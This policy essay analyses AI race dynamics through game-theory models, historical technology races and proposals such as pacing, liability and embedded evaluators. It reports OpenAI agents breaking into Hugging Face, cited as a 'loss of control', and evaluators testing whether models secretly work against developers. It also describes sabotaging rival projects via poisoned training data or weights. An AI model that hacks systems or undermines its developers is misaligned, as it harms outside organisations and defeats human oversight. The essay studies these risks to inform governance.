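More transparency does not always help. In the July paper, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop but never restart, and that think their rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be a fanatic, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Faster detection can then make matters worse for a while, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop than go first. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is quick enough.

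Verification between states is also difficult because inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a country is keeping an agreement, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian systems are hard to tell apart and both will be widespread. They think an agreement on superintelligence would be easier to verify, since building it would require enormous data centres that satellites could see. Informants, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence.

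That distinction looks less clear in 2026 than it did in 2024. Companies use the same kinds of data centres to serve customers and to train new models, and satellite images don't show which of the two the chips are doing. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would also become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

Imperfect inspections may still be useful. Inspections that raised a government's confidence in its rival from 40 to 70 per cent would change its decision in the trust dilemma that requires 50 per cent, but they would not be enough for a critic who needs 90 per cent.

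### Unequal fears and more than two parties

Most of these calculations assume that both sides agree on how dangerous racing is. Suppose one government thinks *K* is 1 and the other thinks it is 3. The less worried government will race whatever the other does. The more worried one would pause if its rival did, but it races too once it understands what its rival believes. If it thought *K* was 5, it would pause even while its rival kept racing. The two governments don't pause together in either case, so evidence of danger that both accept may do more to bring about a joint pause than a promise would.

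Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's dangers, while the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal has published one. Yet people who make the race argument usually assume that China is the reckless party. Public statements may not reflect what either government privately believes. If these do, China has as much reason as the United States to doubt that its rival will stop.

Every additional party makes a pause harder to trust. If a government has five rivals and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all five will is about 59 per cent, assuming they decide independently. At 80 per cent each, it is about 33 per cent. Roussel and colleagues studied only two states because so few have enough computing power and talent, and they expect more competitors to make a moratorium less stable. Good monitoring can offset this. In the July model, if every firm sees immediately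 when another stops, the argument for stopping holds for any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the rest will notice and respond.

### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

A state that cannot trust its rival might threaten it instead. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, in which any state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Hackers or insiders could then secretly damage its training data or model weights. If that failed, a rival could openly attack the power supply or cooling of the project's data centres and, as a last resort, bomb the centres.

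In the payoff table, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at *K* = 1. But suppose that any state that races also expects to lose *S* to sabotage. If *S* is more than 1, a state does better to pause when its rival pauses, and if *S* is more than 3, it does better to pause whatever its rival does. Neither state has to trust the other, or even believe that superintelligence is dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage already exists, because data centres are hard to protect from hackers and harder to protect from missiles.

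*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that this kind of deterrence would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it, though states could improve both abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack, to build data centres far from cities, and to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Without these measures, a country might bomb a data centre that was being used only to answer customers' questions.

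Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that governments would carry out the threat. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may regard it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to start a war with a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. But they point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power, and think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. If they are right, the threat would be least credible early on, when sabotage would be safest.

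Two of the same authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warned in *Against racing to AGI* that the arrangement could become dangerously unstable if AI projects became resistant to hacking, because only physical attacks would then be left. That puts deterrence in conflict with other safety measures. Better security protects American laboratories from theft, but would also make it harder for China to sabotage an American project without bombing it. Better security in China would likewise make sabotage harder for the United States.

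## How earlier technology races ended

Governments have raced each other for new technologies many times since 1939. Some races ended because one side reached the goal, gave up or could not pay. Others ended because the threat proved false, both sides accepted limits, or the goal turned out to be worth less than expected. In several of these races people made something close to the race argument, and historians can now check whether the rival was really racing and how the hurry affected safety.

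### Rivals that were not racing

The United States began its atomic bomb project because scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, in Berlin in December 1938, and the German government started a uranium programme the following April. In 1940 Werner Heisenberg's reactor experiments were still comparable to Enrico Fermi's in New York, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*.

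By the middle of 1942 Germany and the United States were no longer competing to build an atomic bomb. That June Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. In the same month Arthur Compton, who led the plutonium research in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on America in 1943. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) argues that a German bomb programme "was never started". It puts Germany's wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, while the Americans spent $2 billion. The historian Mark Walker thinks the German scientists tried harder than this suggests, but he agrees that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

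The Americans did not know this. Without firm evidence to the contrary, they assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full capacity of German industry, according to the Nuclear Museum. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he could not rely on that conclusion while any definite possibility of a German bomb remained. In November 1944 Alsos, an intelligence team following the Allied armies, found strong evidence in Strasbourg that the Germans had not got beyond research. The last doubts disappeared in April 1945. The Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

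The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because he no longer saw a reason for it. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls why colleagues with similar doubts stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat also remembered Groves saying in March 1944, before the project lost its original purpose, that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat was writing about 40 years later.

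Groves worried that Germany would use forced labour and skip safety precautions to build a bomb faster, much as Americans now worry about China. But his own project took shortcuts too. At Hanford, in Washington state, operators processed reactor fuel before much of its radioactive iodine had decayed, in order to get plutonium sooner. The largest releases of iodine over the surrounding farms came in 1945, after the discovery in Strasbourg. (The war with Japan was still a reason to hurry for most of that year.)

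Even so, starting the project was not foolish. Popp and his co-authors think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by mid-1940, and nobody in America could rule that out. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because outsiders can test Chinese models soon after their release, whereas Americans could not inspect Heisenberg's reactor. A similar mistake today would more likely concern a secret government project or Beijing's intentions.

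The "missile gap" was a mistake about both the number of Soviet missiles and Soviet intentions. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more missiles than the United States. The estimates below come from a 1968 review in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and the final count comes from a later intelligence estimate published by the State Department.

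| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in service |
| Later count of first-generation missiles | 4 launchers at one base |

The essay *Are you really in a race?* compares AI with the bomb project and the missile gap. It reports that the United States had about 40 ICBMs in service by the autumn of 1961.

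Soviet secrecy and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about mass production explain part of the error. Analysts also reasoned that the Soviets could have missile bases they had not found. Bird and Bird add in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the armed services knew the estimates would affect their budgets. In 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, expected the Soviets to have about 200 missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50.

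Better information ended the dispute. The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) shows that the Air Force's intelligence chief still dissented from the September 1961 estimate and put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers. One of his reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". He inferred Soviet capability from Soviet behavior, an error that Zilan Qian sees in American views of Chinese AI.

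Fear of the missile gap nevertheless had lasting effects. The United States funded about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once and deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after learning that the gap did not exist. By mid-1964 the Soviets had more than 200 launchers. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the American effort brought ICBMs forward by about five years, but that is hard to test. The Soviets had been developing a smaller, more practical missile since about 1958, so they would probably have built up their forces anyway.

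Fear of a surprise missile attack also led the Air Force to keep bombers with nuclear weapons in the air so that missiles could not destroy them on the ground. The flights stopped only after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. By then, the missile gap had been known to be false for more than six years.

Governments can also underestimate a rival. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949, four years after the Americans. So the two false alarms are a reason to find out what a rival is doing rather than assume it is doing nothing.

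### The Moon race

In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, which gave the Moon race an unusually clear end point. The Soviet Union was ahead in space but was not yet trying to land anyone on the Moon. It secretly approved a landing programme in 1964.

Kennedy twice tried to turn the race into a joint project. He raised the idea with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961. Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then made disarmament a condition, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025). Kennedy proposed it again at the United Nations in September 1963. By then costs were rising and critics doubted the mission's scientific value, according to Scientific American's *The Forgotten JFK Proposal*. Another Smithsonian Magazine article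 reports that advisers had also told him cooperation would let him relax the deadline.

Moscow did not commit itself to Kennedy's offer. Some historians think Khrushchev suspected a ploy to open up Soviet society. The offer also caused a backlash among Kennedy's own supporters in Congress, according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*. An American president who offers to share the lead in AI could expect similar suspicion from the rival government and a similar backlash from supporters in Congress.

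The United States and the Soviet Union both took fatal risks in the race to the Moon. In January 1967 three American astronauts died in a fire during a ground test, in a capsule that NASA had filled with pure oxygen. In April the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1 crashed, after Soviet managers had launched it with many known faults. NASA spent more than 20 months fixing its spacecraft before it flew a crew again, and still reached the Moon first, in July 1969. Komarov's death had halted Soviet crewed flights for a year and a half, so NASA lost little of its lead while it made its spacecraft safer.

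In 1974 the Soviet Union gave up trying to land people on the Moon, after its Moon rocket had failed on all four launches. NASA had already dropped three planned landings, mostly to save money. In July 1975 an Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soyuz in orbit. Cooperating was much easier once neither government could win anything by refusing. But the Soviets lost only prestige in the Moon race. A country that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage could not accept losing first and cooperating afterwards.

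### Limits on missile defence and biological weapons

Both superpowers competed over missile defence. American intelligence described an extensive, high-priority Soviet programme in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–3–61* (1961), and the United States developed defences of its own. Each side could answer the other's defences with more warheads, which were generally cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, so both could spend a great deal and end up no safer.

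In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors each. The countries reduced this to one site each in 1974. A second agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Both countries relied on satellites instead of inspectors to check compliance, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

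This worked because missile silos and large radars take years to build and are hard to hide. According to the CIA review, American intelligence had been able to count Soviet ICBM launchers accurately since 1961, so the satellites that disproved the missile gap could also be used to check an agreement. In 1983 the satellites detected a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

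The limits did not end the arms race. They covered launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Russia then declared the later START II arms treaty void, according to NTI's *Plesetsk Cosmodrome*. Still, two hostile governments kept limits on missile defence for 30 years, which is good evidence against the claim that a rival will never restrain itself.

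The history of biological weapons is much better evidence for that claim. Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the two superpowers and many other countries signed a convention that banned the weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly under cover of civilian work on medicines and vaccines.

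*Are you really in a race?* attributes the Soviet biological weapons programme at least in part to another mistaken belief, that the Americans were ahead and would cheat too. If so, even when the Americans gave up their biological weapons, they did not convince a rival that could not check. But Soviet generals may simply have wanted the weapons and seen that nobody could catch them. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat and did not admit the truth until 1992.

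The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union cheated for almost 20 years. The United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and biological weapons were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. A secret AI programme could be far more useful to a government that broke an agreement, so this case is weak evidence that a country would lose little by holding back on AI.

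### The airliner that America did not build

In the 1960s Britain and France were building a supersonic airliner, Concorde, and the Soviet Union was building another, the Tu-144. Kennedy committed the United States in 1963 to building a larger and faster one. Nixon later argued that the country had to build it to keep its lead in air transport. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms and possible damage to the ozone layer. In March 1971 Congress cut off funding before Boeing had finished a prototype.

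The rivals kept building supersonic airliners but gained little from them. The Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months. British Airways and Air France flew 14 Concordes between them, because the aircraft burned too much fuel and many countries banned supersonic flight over land. Boeing sold the slower 747 to airlines all over the world.

The race to build a supersonic airliner is the closest precedent for citing a race as an argument against environmental limits, and the people who made that argument overestimated what winning would be worth. Defenders of Concorde could reply that European companies learned to build aircraft together through the project, which may have helped Airbus become Boeing's equal decades later. A larger problem with the analogy to AI is that airlines never wanted many supersonic aircraft, whereas AI companies already have many paying customers.

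### How often arms races end in war

The six cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how races usually end. Political scientists have looked for patterns in larger sets, beginning with Samuel Huntington's 1958 essay "Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results". Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up between two states or coalitions, caused by conflicting aims or mutual fear. He listed 13 since 1840. Five ended in war, four in the Second World War, and at least three ended in agreements, including the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930.

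Huntington thought that races in quantity, where each side builds more of the same weapon, were more likely to end in war than races in quality, where each side tries to invent a better one. He reasoned that a new weapon partly resets the competition, so neither side falls hopelessly behind. The AI race is closer to a race in quality, but someone who expects the first superintelligence to settle the competition permanently would reject Huntington's reasoning, since the other side might never get a chance to catch up.

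Later researchers used statistics, and at first their results differed widely. Michael Wallace (1979) studied 99 serious disputes between states from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 led to war (82 per cent), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent). Critics pointed out that he had counted each world war many times, once for every pair of countries that fought. Paul Diehl (1983) combined such cases and measured build-ups differently. He found that 3 of 12 disputes with a mutual build-up led to war (25 per cent), compared with 10 of 74 without one (14 per cent).

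Susan Sample re-examined the disagreement in 1997 and found that disputes between major powers were more likely to lead to war when both sides had been arming. In later work, she found this pattern in disputes before 1945 but not in those afterwards, possibly because nuclear weapons made leaders more careful.

These studies begin with disputes, so they leave out any arms race that never led to one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) tried to avoid this by first identifying races from rapid growth in both rivals' military spending or personnel over three years. They still found that races made disputes and wars more likely. But governments also arm because they expect a war, so some of the wars would have happened without a race. All of this research measures armies and budgets, not software that private companies develop. It gives some reason to worry about an AI race between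 nuclear powers, but no usable estimate of the chance of war and even less evidence about how often races end in agreement.

### Where AI differs

Governments paid for most of the work in the six races, so a president or a legislature could end a race by refusing more money. The atomic bomb project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in their most expensive year. Alvin Wang Graylin estimates American spending on AI at more than $1 trillion a year, which is roughly 3 per cent of GDP. Most of that money is private, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop it, and the companies would lobby against the law. Investors could still end the race by losing confidence, much as airlines ended Concorde's prospects by not buying it.

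Limits are also harder to agree on when a technology has civilian value. Neither country lost customers because of the ABM Treaty, but a limit on AI might delay a medical discovery or put a company out of business. Civilian uses can also hide violations, as Soviet vaccine research did.

AI is much easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. Spies gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the American bomb, but it still needed reactors and factories before it could build one. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has a finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. A limit on AI may therefore eventually work only if more countries and companies accept it.

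AI development is harder for rivals to see than missile silos but easier to see than biological laboratories. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing. A treaty that limited the number of large data centres could therefore rely on satellites, as the ABM Treaty did. A treaty that limited what developers do inside them would need inspectors or some other way to check, or it would be as hard to verify as the biological weapons convention.

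The Apollo program could stop after the Moon landing because everyone agreed the race was over. The AI race has no agreed finish, so a government that suspends a safeguard "until we win" has not said when it will restore the safeguard. Even learning that a rival is far behind may not end the race, since the United States kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had far fewer.

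## Proposals to direct the AI race toward safety

Someone who accepts that companies and countries are racing can still try to change what they race for, the rules they follow, or how fast they go. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all then worked with OpenAI, offered an early guide to such proposals in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that a company is more likely to cooperate on safety if:

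- it trusts its rivals to cooperate;
- it gains more when everyone cooperates;
- it loses less if it turns out to be the only one cooperating;
- it gains less by taking advantage of a careful rival;
- it suffers more when nobody cooperates.

The last four correspond to the four payoffs in the earlier table for two states that either pause or race. Trust is how likely each state thinks its rival is to pause. A proposal that affects none of the five is unlikely to change anyone's behavior.

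### Changing the prize

In a race to the top, customers, staff and regulators reward the safer company, so it gives up less by being careful. This works only if they can tell which company is safer. A customer can easily see whether a chatbot is quick and clever, but not whether its developer tested it for deception.

Amodei uses the phrase to mean showing that a responsible practice is feasible, then letting competition for recruits, customers and good publicity spread it. He wrote in November 2026 that it doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". His main evidence is his own account of what recruits told other companies. A better-documented example is his promise on 12 September to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI, and by the end of the month the White House accord had called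 for outside assessments across the industry.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which pushes its rivals to do the same. He thinks this isn't worth it if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate. He also worries that applicants praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised, which would give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about. Amodei replies to the first objection that a company can get others to improve without being in the lead, though it has less influence. But that also weakens the case for Anthropic staying at the front.

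The *Windfall Clause*, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, is a promise by AI companies to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. In Armstrong's race model, the clause could reduce enmity, because a team minds losing less if it values what the winner gives away. In the earlier example, the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is 1 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. Requiring the winner to give away half its prize would lower the risk to 40 per cent if the teams valued the donations as much as their own profits, and to 55 per cent if they valued them half as much. The risk would stay at 70 per cent if they didn't value the donations at all.

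The share also has to be large. In one of O'Keefe's illustrations, a company would give away nothing until its yearly profits reached 0.1 per cent of world output. It would then give away 1 per cent of profits between that level and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of any profits beyond that. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company earning $2 trillion would give away roughly $170 billion, or 8.5 per cent of its profits. In the example above, that would lower the risk only from 70 to about 67 per cent, even if every team valued the donations fully.

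Bova and colleagues found that companies would benefit from joining a windfall clause, a promise to share extremely large future profits, in a wide range of scenarios, and more often when the race was more dangerous. But a promise about distant profits is hard to enforce. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019 and said any excess would go to its nonprofit parent, then removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26 per cent instead, so it still shares in the company's gains.

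Governments can create prizes of their own. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The organisers planted flaws for the final, and the systems found about three-quarters of them and repaired about 60 per cent. Governments could also promise to buy defensive tools that meet a published standard, which would give companies a reason to develop them before a private market existed.

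Tools that find flaws can also help attackers, although defenders can use them first and have access to their own code. A bigger limitation is the small amount of money. DARPA's contest offered $29.5 million in prizes, about 3 cents for every $1,000 of yearly American spending on AI, by Alvin Wang Graylin's estimate.

Another way to change the prize is for countries to compete over useful applications instead of AGI. The more the rewards depend on thousands of separate products, the less any country gains from finishing slightly ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that less decisive races are usually less dangerous. The American and Chinese governments sometimes talk this way already. China has targets for adoption, and David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology.

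However, companies often use the same general-purpose model for both purposes, and selling applications pays for the next frontier model. Governments can avoid this problem by paying for specialised systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for instance, helps biologists by predicting the shapes of proteins, but it cannot run a cyberattack. Such funding would bring benefits sooner, but it would give OpenAI or DeepSeek no reason to stop pursuing AGI.

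### Changing the rules

In the race models, a minimum standard that binds every competitor makes the race safer without changing who wins. One government can set such a standard for the companies under its control. Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum requirements and lets states set stricter ones. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast companies develop frontier AI.

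Rules of this kind work only if someone can tell real compliance from paperwork. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could define a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He says Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and another that reflects what it really does. Independent audits would help if the auditors knew what a good report looks like and could reject a bad one.

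Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, so a careless company gains less from moving first. A government can introduce it alone, without having to decide which precautions are best. But a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for a $5 trillion disaster, so liability covers at most a fifth of the harm. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. Judges would then have to estimate how close a company had come to a disaster, which is difficult even for specialists.

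California provided an early test when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". It is too early in the case to tell how a court would value accidents that did limited damage. Amodei opposes any law that would protect companies from liability just for following safety rules, but he also thinks liability alone is not enough.

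Governments can reward safety as well as punish recklessness. Han, Pereira and colleagues compared the two in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), which models a race where penalties slow down unsafe teams and rewards speed up safe ones. Rewards work better when the risk is low, because penalties can then suppress useful innovation.

In the earlier example, unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and two unsafe teams earn 1.2 times as much as two safe teams. A penalty that made unsafe teams slower than safe ones would make safe play win, but would reduce earnings from 1.2 to 1. A reward that raised the speed of safe teams to 1.6 would also make safe play win, and would raise earnings to 1.6, not counting the cost of the reward.

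The reward for passing safety tests might be extra computing power or quicker permits for data centres. But this result treats speed as a benefit, so it does little to address the concern that safety research can't keep up. A company could pass the tests and use the extra chips to develop something nobody knows how to test.

### Changing the speed

*Pacing* means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up, without a permanent halt. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). More than 1,200 people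 signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by early August, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The letter asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company and said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A slowdown with no date is easy to support. Supporters can reply that companies won't be able to agree on one in an emergency if nobody has worked out how to check that everyone is complying. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but if they would really stop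 when others did, they are in a trust dilemma, and ways of checking compliance could be enough to change what they do.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance AI without adequate checks.
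3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify an agreement.

A single company can take the first step. The second requires several companies and probably a government, because competitors that agree to delay their products may break competition law. The third requires China's participation.

Amodei said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is one executive's guess, though his company's own models have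 broken into other organisations.

The proposal relies heavily on America's lead. If American companies took an extra year to reach some dangerous level of capability, Chinese companies, which are about seven months behind, would get there five months before them at their present speed. The United States would stay ahead only if China also lost at least five months. Some of that delay could happen automatically, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. For the rest, Amodei wants tighter chip controls, better protection against theft and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. However, blocking distillation would reduce the automatic delay.

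Some critics suspect that pacing would protect the companies already in front. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing when Amodei published his essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some readers took the essay for marketing. An agreement among leading companies could also keep newcomers out if it required them to pay for evaluators and audits before they had any revenue. But a limit that applies only at the frontier would disadvantage the leaders most, because everyone else could keep catching up. Whether pacing favors incumbents depends on which companies it covers, and a revenue threshold like the one in California's law would exempt most newcomers.

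The objection that China would not follow is harder to answer. Trump gave it as a reason to reject a slowdown, and China's state press has treated the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Mowshowitz replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. This argument supports a delay of a few months, but not the extra year or two that Amodei wrote about.

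Other critics object that Amodei keeps the race framing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model should matter more than factories, energy or alliances. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States could control an AI powerful enough to provide that advantage. Amodei could answer that officials who already believe in the race will only consider a slowdown that preserves the American lead. He may be right about US officials, but China would have a reason to refuse a slowdown on those terms.

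### Evaluators inside the companies

The promise to admit evaluators was specific enough to check. Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material.

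OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from CNA, ITPro and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
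| Anthropic | SecureBio | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | METR | Whether models behave as intended, and how OpenAI monitors them | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI may withhold information and chooses which staff to make available |
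| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has come fairly close to its promise, at least with METR. OpenAI has not. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its own assessment only six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI called it a first phase, so the access may improve. (The parent organisation of Mother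 Jones, one of the harsher critics, is suing OpenAI.)

The race to the top partly worked in this case. OpenAI copied the idea within days and delivered a weaker version two months later. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, and Reuters had reported that both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. Musk's three-word statement of support for Amodei included no policy.

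Even with full access, evaluators will need more people, more time or better tools to confirm that a company is keeping to a speed limit. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents much less reliable than people. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident.

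### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. Their diplomats had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but announced no agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

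After Xi visited Washington in late September, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House promised another exchange by November. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments described the subject differently, with the American statement referring to "SI" and the Chinese one to "AI".

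Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to the newspaper's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

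That understanding covers more than the 2024 one but is less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. In the Chinese account, relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is technically involved, but Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the governments define which decisions people must make.

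Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", so it is weak evidence that either country would accept a limit that weakened its position in the race. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but his government tightened chip controls on China in the same week.

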